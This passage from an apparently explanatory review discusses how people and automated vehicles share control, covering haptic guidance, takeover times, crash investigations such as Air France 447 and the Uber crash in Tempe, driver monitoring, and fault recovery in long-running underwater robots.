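If k is 1 per second, a vehicle with 10 metres of clearance may approach the obstacle at up to 10 metres per second, and one with 2 metres at up to 2 metres per second, so the vehicle never reaches the obstacle. This limit prevents a crash into the rock, but the vehicle may stop in front of it, because the limit does not by itself determine which side to pass on.

### Haptic shared control

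In haptic shared control, a motor on the steering wheel or stick pushes towards the machine's preferred command. The person feels the push and can go along with it or resist. Mbanisi and Gennert (2022), in *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots*, used a joystick whose force was proportional to the disagreement:

F = K·(u_machine − u_human)

The person can easily override the machine when the gain K is low, but may be unable to when it is high.

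Haptic control does not remove the problem of the rock, because opposite pushes can still cancel out and hold the wheel straight. But the operator can feel the disagreement, which ordinary blending hides, and can push harder or give way.

An operator who feels a force on the joystick learns which way to move but not why. Fifteen people used Mbanisi and Gennert's joystick to steer a virtual robot through a crowd. They preferred having both the forces and a suggested path drawn on the screen to having either alone, and the drawn path helped them better understand what the machine was doing. The combination did not improve their steering.

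There is some evidence that haptic control prevents collisions. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating warnings for drivers, cites a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time with haptic control and 21.2% without.

### What happens when either side makes a mistake

In *Who's the Boss?* (2020), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether a person and a machine can cover for each other's mistakes. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at a constant 10 metres per second. Each run had ten obstacles in the middle of the road, and each came into view about four seconds before the vehicle reached it. Two were invisible to the driver and another two to the machine. Drivers knew this, but not which obstacles were affected.

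The team compared three schemes. Under "autopilot", the machine steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. Under "active safety", the driver steered until the machine detected a likely collision and took over. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the machine both acted on the steering wheel throughout. Each driver did three runs with each scheme.

| Obstacles hit | Active safety | Haptic shared control | Autopilot |
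|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to both (198 per scheme) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Invisible to the driver (66 per scheme) | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Invisible to the machine (66 per scheme) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| All obstacles (330 per scheme) | 22 | 6 | 10 |

A driver or machine working alone hit every obstacle it could not detect, and all three schemes prevented many of these collisions. The weakest result came from active safety when only the machine could detect the obstacle. Drivers often refused to let go of the wheel when it moved for no reason they could see, and some steered into the obstacle.

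Sharing control also introduced new mistakes. Working alone, drivers and machines avoided all 288 obstacles they could detect, but together they hit 9 of the 594 visible to both. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the second party to a back-seat driver, who can cause errors as well as prevent them.

They conclude that haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. The collision counts only weakly support this, because six hits against ten is a small difference and the choice of scheme had no statistically significant effect on total hits. Active safety did significantly worse than the other two schemes when the driver could not see the obstacle. Haptic control did lead to significantly tidier manoeuvres, with drivers starting to swerve 11.3 metres before the obstacle, compared with 10.4 metres under autopilot, a gain of less than a tenth of a second at that speed.

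The drivers also met an obstacle every four or five seconds and expected one in five to be invisible to the machine. Real failures are much rarer, and people who don't expect them may respond more slowly.

Haptic control had a clearer advantage in reaction time in a more recent experiment. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The drivers overtook slower traffic on a rural road at 50 km/h, controlling the steering but not the speed. In each automated run, the machine steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them.

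The drivers used both haptic shared control and traded control. Under traded control, they gained full control by applying more than a small torque (0.2 newton metres) to the wheel. Under haptic control, they reacted sooner, needed less force and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist. This may have been because their hands were already working against the machine when it went wrong. However, the two modes used different signals to detect the driver's response, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time.

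Drivers who took longer to respond tended to report feeling more in control. They also felt less understood by the vehicle when they and the machine pushed against each other. George and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary because they tested young people from one university with deliberately simple versions of both modes. Their traded control had no alarm or request to take over, which a commercial system might have.

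### Drawing or choosing a path

Trajectory guidance lets the operator direct a longer stretch of driving at once. The operator of a stuck delivery vehicle might draw a path around a parked lorry for the vehicle to follow. Because the vehicle makes the rapid corrections itself, network delay matters much less than in direct remote driving.

The term covers several arrangements, which differ in who checks the path. At the Technical University of Munich, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, compared six ways for a distant person to help an automated vehicle that cannot continue:

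- Direct control: the person steers and sets the speed.
- Shared control: the person drives, but the vehicle changes any command that would be unsafe.
- Trajectory guidance: the person defines a trajectory, and the vehicle follows it.
- Waypoint guidance: the person marks points along a route, and the vehicle checks them and plans its own motion.
- Collaborative planning: the vehicle suggests paths, and the person picks one.
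- Perception modification: the person corrects the vehicle's picture of its surroundings, for instance by deleting an obstacle that isn't there, and the vehicle then drives on by itself.

The last three are forms of remote assistance. Shared control has its wider meaning here, which takes in safeguarded teleoperation.

Eight experts from universities and companies watched videos of five simulated situations and ranked the concepts for each, with 1 as the best.

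| Situation | Direct control | Shared control | Trajectory guidance | Waypoint guidance | Collaborative planning | Perception modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False obstacle | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Roadworks | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Badly parked car at junction | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Double-parked car | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Left turn across traffic | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

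The experts preferred remote assistance when the problem was static and easy to see. For a left turn through moving traffic, they wanted someone who could keep adjusting. They ranked shared control last for the false obstacle, probably because a vehicle that wrongly detects an obstacle will also stop the operator from driving through it.

Shared control ranked first overall because the experts thought it would work in the widest range of situations. Perception modification and collaborative planning tied for second, and trajectory guidance came last. Brecht and colleagues recommend that a remote-support system offer the top three.

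These rankings are expert opinions about systems that nobody operated during the workshop. The experts also assumed that trajectory guidance had no collision avoidance, which counted against it. A version that checked the drawn path for obstacles might have ranked higher, though the experts also objected that the operator cannot easily change the path once the vehicle has started to follow it.

It is also unclear whether the operator should watch while the vehicle follows a path. If so, the operator has to supervise as well as choose paths, and can help fewer vehicles.

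### Planning for a person who may not be ready

Under traded control, a vehicle needs to plan for handing control to the person. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) argues that this plan must account for the chance that the person responds late, makes a mistake or doesn't respond.

Suppose a car can drive itself on a motorway but not through roadworks 3 kilometres ahead. At 108 km/h, it will reach them in 100 seconds. If it asks the driver to take over 10 seconds before the roadworks, and 95% of drivers are ready by then, one car in twenty will arrive without a driver ready to take over. A better plan is to ask at once. If there is a lay-by 1 kilometre before the roadworks, the driver has about 67 seconds to respond, and the car can pull in if the driver doesn't.

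Repeating a request to the driver is less useful than it would be if each request failed independently. With an independent 5% chance of failure for each, three requests would all fail only about once in 8,000 occasions. The real rate is likely to be higher because a sleeping driver who misses the first request will probably miss the next two as well.

Zilberstein calls a vehicle's state "live" if the vehicle can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and a "dead end" if it cannot. A car waiting in a lay-by is in a live state, while a crashed car is in a dead end. He calls a system "strong" if its plans account for human actions and always keep it safe until the person acts. A system is "weak" if it plans for human help but cannot guarantee its safety until the person acts.

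To build a strong system, Zilberstein proposes that the planner should first keep the system in a live state and only then consider cost. For example, a 30-minute route might have nowhere to stop before the driver must take over, while a 36-minute route has a lay-by before that point. A planner that minimises average journey time may choose the shorter route if the driver is usually ready, but Zilberstein's planner would choose the longer one.

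The guarantee depends on how accurately the system models the person, and it assumes that the person will eventually act. A model based on alert drivers would give a tired driver too little time. Zilberstein presents the approach as a direction for research and reports no trials of it.

A plan also has to allow for a person who acts when they should not. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a book, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. If touching the wheel gives the driver full control, the car may leave a safe path for a dangerous one. Zilberstein would have a strong system override actions that lead to a dead end, but this has the same drawback as the collision guard, because the driver may have noticed something the machine did not detect.

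Despite these risks, traded control can perform as well as combining commands, or better. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, takeover had the highest success rate with the real robot arm. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) reports similar outcomes for shared control and switching in a user study of a simulated telepresence robot.

### Confusion about who is in charge

Pilots and researchers call it mode confusion when an aircraft's automation does something the crew did not expect. On other vehicles, each way of dividing the work between person and machine creates its own version of this problem.

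With blending, the vehicle may not move the way the operator steered. A remote operator cannot easily tell whether the machine changed the command, the network delayed it or the wheels slipped. Haptic control makes the machine's influence easier to notice, but not always easier to understand. Drivers in the Delft experiment complained when the wheel resisted them or the machine seemed to have a different goal.

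With trajectory guidance, confusion about who should respond to hazards is most likely after the operator has sent the path. If a pedestrian then steps into the road, the operator may expect the vehicle to stop, while the vehicle's designers may have expected the operator to keep watching.

Traded control needs a clear signal for each change of driver, and the signal can be easy to give by accident. In the Delft version, the machine began to take back control once the driver stopped pushing on the wheel for more than a second. A driver who relaxed after steering away from the motorcyclist could therefore return control to the machine that had just failed to detect the rider. Under active safety in the Michigan study, the machine switched itself off after passing an obstacle, and the driver had to steer back to the middle of the road.

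George and colleagues recommend making it easy for drivers to intervene, showing them what the machine intends to do and making clear who has authority. Fixed rules can help clarify authority. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with a real robot arm, once someone opened or closed the gripper, the machine could not reverse that choice for five seconds. This made accidental drops less likely, but an operator who did not know about the time limit could still be surprised when it ended.

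## Can the operator take over in time?

Every way of sharing the work leaves the operator to handle some failures. Under traded control and at SAE Level 3, the operator may not be driving when a failure occurs and must start driving competently within seconds. At Level 2, the operator often has to notice the failure without an alarm before responding to it.

Supervising is a different job from driving. A supervisor may watch for an hour with nothing to do, then have to take over in a situation the vehicle cannot handle. Attention drifts during that hour, and driving skill can fade over months of supervising. When the alarm sounds, the supervisor has to rebuild situation awareness while the vehicle keeps moving.

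### The tasks that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the difficulty of taking over from an automated system decades before cars could steer themselves. It dealt mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She argues that the designer regards people as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. The two main ones are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly.

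Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950. After about 30 minutes of watching a display that rarely changes, even motivated observers stop noticing changes reliably. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. A long run of good performance makes the problem worse because operators stop checking a system that always seems to work, which researchers call complacency.

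The operator also has no good way to check the machine's decisions. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without practice, especially the sense of how much to adjust the controls and when. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the expert may control the plant like a beginner. If the plant then responds oddly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a fault or the operator's own clumsy correction. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.

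The operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has no time for this. She concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control can do. A very reliable system may therefore require the most spending on training, because it rarely needs the operator's help.

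She bases her argument on other people's research, and not all of it applies directly to cars. A driver who uses automation on the motorway still drives by hand in town, which should slow the loss of skill. A busy road also gives the driver more to look at than a steady gauge would. But a plant operator may have several minutes to work out what is wrong, and a driver rarely has that long.

### What a takeover depends on

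The Lloyd's Register Foundation review names four factors that affect whether a takeover succeeds:

- how much the person has to absorb before making the next critical decision
- how much time is left before that decision
- the person's training or skill in making critical decisions
- how attentive the person was beforehand

The review's example is a car that suddenly enters smoke, fog or heavy rain and can no longer interpret its surroundings. An alert driver may cope, but one whose car has been driving itself for some time will probably react too late or do the wrong thing, because there is too much to take in at once.

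Better automation tends to make most of these factors worse. Operators who rarely need to step in pay less attention and get less practice. The review's experts also expect the situations that a more capable machine can't handle to be more complex, so the operator has more to understand when taking over. Designers can most directly improve the time available, by making the vehicle detect trouble sooner or slow down while it waits for the operator.

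### How long people take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from a request, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover times for 520 conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

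At 100 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in 3 seconds. If the driver then brakes hard on a dry road, the car needs about 48 more metres to stop, roughly 130 metres in total.

Differences among drivers matter more for safety than the 1.45-second difference in averages between conditions, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread among drivers. In the slowest condition, which gave drivers a 60-second countdown, the standard deviation among drivers was 9.3 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier research in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

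Some of the pooled experiments compared two conditions directly, which shows what speeds people up or slows them down.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds shorter |
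| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 seconds longer |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from at most five studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

The last row shows that drivers tend to take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers with 3 seconds available took an average of 1.14 seconds, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. A short average may therefore come from drivers grabbing the wheel in alarm, and it does not mean that a short warning is safe. Earlier reviews estimated that a distracted driver needs more than 7 seconds, or suggested that 10 is adequate.

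Nearly all of these 129 experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. The participants also knew they were in an experiment on automated driving. Their second takeover was one second faster than their first, whereas an owner's first serious takeover might come after months of uneventful trips.

### Three experiments on test tracks

Tests in real cars are more realistic, even on a closed track. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) describes three such experiments for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Other vehicles drove nearby to imitate highway traffic. The research team included staff from General Motors and Google's self-driving car project.

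In the first experiment, 25 people spent 90 minutes in a Level 2 car. An experimenter gave them tasks such as sending an email or entering an address, and the car repeatedly alerted them to take control. Some alerts were only a light, while others added a vibration in the seat. In the second experiment, 56 people spent three one-hour sessions in a Level 2 car, and the experimenter secretly made it drift out of its lane. The car gave a warning during only some of these drifts.

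In the third experiment, 25 people rode in a car that simulated Level 3 automation, with a tablet they could use as they liked. Each received one staged warning, which began with a countdown and became more urgent, and two alerts to take over immediately. One of these alerts came as a box appeared on the road ahead.

| Situation | Average time to regain control |
|---|---|
| Level 2, light and seat vibration | 1.3 seconds |
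| Level 2, light only | 4.8 seconds |
| Level 2, lane drift with an alert (second experiment) | 2.4 seconds |
| Level 2, lane drift without an alert (second experiment) | 4.4 seconds |
| Level 3, urgent alert with no hazard | 2.3 seconds |
| Level 3, urgent alert with a box ahead | 2.1 seconds |
| Level 3, staged warning | 17.0 seconds |

In the first experiment, the car was travelling at 50 mph (80 km/h). It covered about 29 metres before people responded to the light and vibration together, and 107 metres before they responded to the light alone. Some people missed the yellow light altogether.

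The figure of 4.4 seconds for a drift without an alert understates how long people took to respond, because it leaves out everyone who did not react. The experimenter had to tell 23 of 49 people to take control, compared with 1 of 54 when the car gave an alert. This is a serious weakness for Level 2, in which the driver is supposed to catch failures that trigger no alert. Because the experimenter had given these people distracting tasks, the result shows how badly supervision can fail when the driver is doing something else, but not how often ordinary drivers would miss a drift.

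The urgent Level 3 alerts worked well, but in easy conditions. The warning came 10 seconds before the car would have reached the box, and the car began braking by itself. People given the staged warning took much longer to respond because it was a prompt to prepare and showed how much time they had. All of them regained control before its third stage.

### Touching the controls and driving well

A quick response is useful only if the driver then does the right thing. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel, the time until the driver takes over, and the quality of the driving that follows. Drivers with better situation awareness put their hands back sooner, but in research by Jia, Huang and Du that the paper cites, they did not always take over sooner, especially in complex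 situations, and did not necessarily drive better afterwards. Agrawal and Peeta likewise found that prior awareness had no significant effect on takeover quality, although mental stress made it worse. Knowing what is around the car may not be enough if the driver has no mental capacity to spare for deciding what to do.

Wang and Zhou examined what happens on real roads after drivers take over from a Level 2 system. They collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers, then kept 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. This excluded cases where the driver had switched the system off only to turn or change lanes.

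One study measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

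These figures do not mean that most takeovers went badly. The change in time to collision follows from a formula:

d(TTC)/dt = −1 + s·b/c²

Here TTC is the time to collision, s is the gap, c is the closing speed and b is the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. In the example above, TTC rises only when b exceeds c²/s, or 3.3 metres per second squared. Braking at anything above half that rate, applied at once and held, would prevent a collision if the car ahead kept its speed. A driver can therefore be braking hard enough to avoid a collision while TTC is still falling. Wang and Zhou found that drivers' peak braking generally exceeded what the situation required.

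The time to recover is more informative. By their estimate, half the drivers in these closing cases had stopped closing on the car ahead, or restored their earlier margin, within about 2.1 seconds. About a quarter needed more than five seconds. A test that ends when the driver touches the brake would not measure this recovery.

The recordings came from the researchers' own cars and from volunteers who used equipment based on openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners install themselves. The drivers were therefore not a random sample, and they may know their cars' limits better than most drivers do.

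### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots on the flight deck took the controls within seconds.

According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, the co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned to the flight deck about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall or tried to recover from it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

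By the usual measure, this was an excellent takeover time. The crew also had minutes rather than seconds, so more time alone would not have saved them. They did not understand the aircraft's state, and the stall warning made it harder to work out. When the measured airspeed became very low, the computers rejected it as invalid and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning could start again.

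The BEA also pointed out that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. This closely fits Bainbridge's argument, because the automation had flown the routine part of the journey and returned control in conditions the pilots had not practised. The Lloyd's Register Foundation review lists the crash among cases in which the design of the display and the handover led people to make errors.

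### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and the one operator on board had the job of watching the road and intervening if needed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency action by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator therefore heard a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to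 respond.

The operator had been looking at a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage.

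An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the Tempe crash or reduce its severity. But Uber had given one person a task that vigilance research suggests people do badly, and hardly checked whether she was doing it. The Air France pilots took over at once but misunderstood the situation, whereas the Tempe driver did not take over until it was too late.

### Keeping people attentive

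Carmakers have tried to solve the problem by monitoring the driver. A camera can track where the driver is looking, or a sensor can detect hands on the wheel, and the car warns the driver if attention lapses.

The second NHTSA experiment supports this approach. One group received a prompt after looking away from the road for 2 seconds, another after 7 seconds, and a third received none. Each prompt began with a light, then added seat vibration and finally sound. Both prompts got people to watch the road more, and the 2-second group was the most attentive overall. But some people ignored the light and waited for the vibration. The average response time also rose from 2.4 seconds in the first hour to 3.0 in the second and third. Blanco and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts did not signal a real problem with the car. They also warn that frequent sounds and vibrations may annoy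 drivers enough to put them off buying the technology.

Two fatal crashes show that a monitoring system on the market can fail to keep a driver attentive. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes how, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed while using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. According to the trade-press article *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the navigation system distracted the San Antonio driver, who did not respond to two alerts about 30 seconds before the crash. In 2026, the NTSB concluded that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. It called for monitoring that detects distraction better and for changes to BlueCruise to keep drivers more attentive.

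One difficulty is that drivers learn what satisfies the monitoring system. Gershon, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls these habits "check behaviors", according to MIT CTL, the institute's transport and logistics centre. A driver might glance at the road just long enough to prevent an alert, or touch the wheel briefly and let go. The camera or sensor then records the driver as attentive, even though their mind is still on something else.

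Another approach is to give the driver more to do. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners of partially automated cars, conducted for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering. The institute suggests that the first design may keep drivers more involved. However, the evidence is what owners said about themselves, and Ford's BlueCruise, the system in both fatal crashes, already works that way.

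Better displays can also help by showing what the machine has detected and what it plans to do. But Bainbridge argued that an operator will not keep watching a display if the system almost never fails. She also warned that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Some field data are more encouraging. Fourteen drivers each spent a month with a Cadillac that had Super Cruise, a hands-free system that monitors the driver's head direction. They drove 5,514 miles with the system on, and it switched itself off 265 times. Just before these events, 83% of the drivers' glances were at the road, so most were supervising as the system requires. Immediately afterwards, the share fell to 68%, perhaps because drivers looked at the dashboard to see what had happened. Even an attentive driver may therefore look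 away at the moment of handover, which is a reason to give the explanation by sound or display it where the driver is already looking.

Wang and Zhou also found signs that drivers were watching. They built a model of how people brake when they close on another car, then compared it with the automated system's behavior before each takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster than the model predicted. The link was modest and does not prove that drivers took over for this reason, but it suggests that many noticed the car braking late and stepped in without being asked.

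### Keep deciding, pause or hand over

The Lloyd's Register Foundation review calls it a "myth" that even skilled operators can suddenly take control safely. Its experts conclude that a machine may do better to keep making decisions, including "a considered or graceful pause", even if it sometimes fails, because its overall chance of success is higher. They want designers to focus on making machines fail well.

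A car should hand over control if the driver is more likely to take over correctly than the car is to pull over safely. Suppose a car loses sight of the lane markings in fog and could pull over safely 90 times in 100. It should pull over if the driver is distracted and would take over correctly 70 times in 100, but hand over if the driver is attentive and would succeed 95 times in 100. The better choice depends on the driver's state and the time left, so a car with a good monitoring system could choose between them. It can also brake while asking the driver to take over, as the car in the third NHTSA experiment did.

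The review gives no such probabilities, and its claim that people cannot take over safely is too broad. Most people on the test tracks regained control within a few seconds when the alert was clear and the situation simple. The claim is more convincing for complex emergencies, where the person has to work out what happened before acting.

Bainbridge had already proposed a rule based on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. A person can handle the shutdown if the process can safely wait several minutes. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. She argued that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable.

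Pausing is easier for some vehicles than others. An underwater vehicle can hover or surface, and a rover can stand still, but an aircraft has to keep flying. A car can stop, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. The victims of the two BlueCruise crashes were in stationary vehicles. The designer therefore has to provide a safe place to stop and a way to reach it, as Zilberstein's planner does with its lay-by.

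A machine must also detect a problem before it can pause. The Uber car did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, so an instruction to pause when uncertain would have helped only if the software had treated its changing classifications as a sign of uncertainty. Wang and Zhou found similar gaps on ordinary roads. In 97 of 323 takeovers in which a car was rapidly closing on another, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded data. The recordings do not show which part of the system was at fault. If the car's own software had the same gap, it had no basis for pausing or asking for help, and only a driver who was already watching could have stepped in.

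## What must a vehicle do to run for days or months without help?

A vehicle in persistent autonomy has to notice its own failures, find their causes and change its plan without help, whereas a car that can no longer interpret the road can ask its driver to take over. It also has to manage its energy, keep its position estimate and maps accurate as the world changes, and always have a way of reaching a minimal-risk condition. A vehicle on a mission of a few hours can often do without some of these abilities because little has time to go wrong.

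### How failures add up over a month

The simplest model of reliability assumes that failures come at random and at a constant average rate. The chance of completing a mission without a failure is then:

R = exp(−t/M)

Here t is the length of the mission and M is the average time between failures. Suppose an underwater vehicle fails once every 100 hours on average. It has a 92% chance of completing an 8-hour mission, but less than a 0.1% chance of completing a 30-day one, because it would fail about seven times on average in those 720 hours.

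To give it a 90% chance of lasting 30 days, its builders could make failures rarer. M would have to rise to about 6,800 hours, or more than nine months. Alternatively, they could accept a failure every 100 hours and enable the vehicle to recover from most of them by itself. If it recovers from a fraction c of its failures, only the others end the mission:

R = exp(−(1 − c)·t/M)

| Share of failures the vehicle recovers from | Chance of completing 30 days |
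|---|---|
| None | 0.07% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 98.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 93% |

A vehicle that recovers from nine in ten failures would complete 99% of its 8-hour missions, but only about half of its month-long ones. The remaining failures are likely to be the hardest to handle, because designers tend to start with the common ones they can foresee.

Real missions can be riskier than this model implies. Marine growth builds up and parts wear out, so the fourth week may be riskier than the first. A vehicle can also be weaker after it recovers from a fault. If it loses one thruster and carries on with the rest, it may not survive losing a second.

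### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

The European project PANDORA (Persistent Autonomy through Learning, Adaptation, Observation and Replanning) tried to build these abilities into underwater vehicles from 2012 to 2015. David Lane, who later led the Lloyd's Register Foundation review, led the project. It aimed for hovering vehicles to inspect and maintain offshore oil equipment for 12 to 48 hours or more without a ship nearby, according to *Persistent autonomy* by Lane, Maurelli and colleagues. The researchers planned to judge success mainly by how much less often a stuck robot called its operator, and also to count the failures it recovered from automatically.

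The vehicle detects failed attempts to turn a valve partly through a sensor in the gripper that measures force and twist. Force pushing back along the arm shows that the gripper has reached the handle, and strong resistance to turning suggests that the valve has jammed. But the arm can complete its movement without setting the valve correctly, so the vehicle also visually measures the angle of each handle on the panel afterwards.

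Finding the cause matters because different causes call for different responses. *PANDORA*, by Lane, Maurelli and colleagues, describes a trial in which an underwater vehicle named Nessie had to inspect pillars at three possible locations. It inspected the first pillar and correctly rejected the second object. While it was moving sideways around the third, the team triggered a failure of its sideways thruster. Its diagnostic software detected the fault. Its knowledge base, a store of facts about the vehicle and its surroundings, linked each thruster to the movements that depended on it, and each movement to the actions that required it. The vehicle could therefore work out that its current inspection pattern was no longer possible, and it switched to one that did not need sideways movement.

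This was a single trial, and the designers had prepared for the fault by giving the vehicle a second pattern. The trial is good evidence that a vehicle can match a known fault to a known alternative, but it did not test whether the vehicle could diagnose a fault missing from its knowledge base.

### Changing the plan

In PANDORA, the vehicle's controllers handled small disturbances without a new plan. If a current pushed the vehicle sideways, they adjusted the thrusters. A planner made a new plan when an action failed or no longer made sense.

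*Toward persistent autonomous intervention in a subsea panel* (Palomeras, Carrera and colleagues, 2015) explains how this planner worked. The planner had a list of possible actions, each with conditions that had to hold beforehand, an expected duration and expected effects. Turning a valve, for instance, required the vehicle to be in front of a panel it had already examined, and was expected to take about two minutes. The arm lost accuracy with use, so it could make only two turns before it needed a three-minute recalibration. The planner used these rules and a list of goals with deadlines to work out a sequence of actions.

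Four kinds of event could lead to a new plan:

- an action failed
- the surroundings changed, or the vehicle discovered something relevant to its goals
- the mission was using more time or energy than expected
- the mission was using less than expected, which left room for extra work

In one example, the vehicle had to turn valves at two panels, each with a deadline, and inspect the structure between them, which had no deadline. The first valve failed to turn. Trying again and then continuing as planned would have made the vehicle late to the second panel, so the planner postponed the inspection and had the vehicle try the valve again. After a second failure, there was no time for a third attempt before moving on, so the planner sent the vehicle to the second panel and scheduled a return to the first.

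A fixed script that retried each failed action could have missed both deadlines. The planner avoided this by planning the whole mission each time. In another test, it skipped one valve to save time for the other. If it could find no plan that fitted the remaining time and energy, it abandoned the task and moved the vehicle to a safe state.

### Learning a skill, and learning from failure

The planner could choose to turn a valve, but it did not specify how to move the arm. The PANDORA team used learning by demonstration to teach the vehicle this movement. An expert controlled the vehicle and its arm through a hand-held device that let the expert feel the forces at the gripper. The computer recorded several demonstrations and built a model of the movement relative to the valve, so the vehicle could use the same model for any valve on the panel. If a current pushed the vehicle off course, the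 model produced a new path to the handle from its new position.

The three parts of the system therefore depended on each other. The learned skill gave the planner an action to use, and the planner used the check afterwards to decide whether to continue, retry or replan. In the initial design, the learning software would also adjust the controllers' targets when a disturbance or poor control caused an action to fail. In the valve-turning system that Palomeras and colleagues describe, the vehicle mainly responded to a failure by updating its record of the valve and its plan, while its movement still came from the demonstrations.

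Expert demonstrations teach a robot little about recovery, because experts seldom get into trouble. In *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), the robot maker Astribot writes that expert recordings rarely show how to correct a failed grasp, so a robot's errors can build up once it departs from what it has seen. For difficult tasks, the company adds recordings of the robot's own attempts, including some in which a person corrected it. These are household robots, but a vehicle that learns from demonstrations faces the same problem, and on a long mission it has nobody to correct it.

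### Turning valves in a tank

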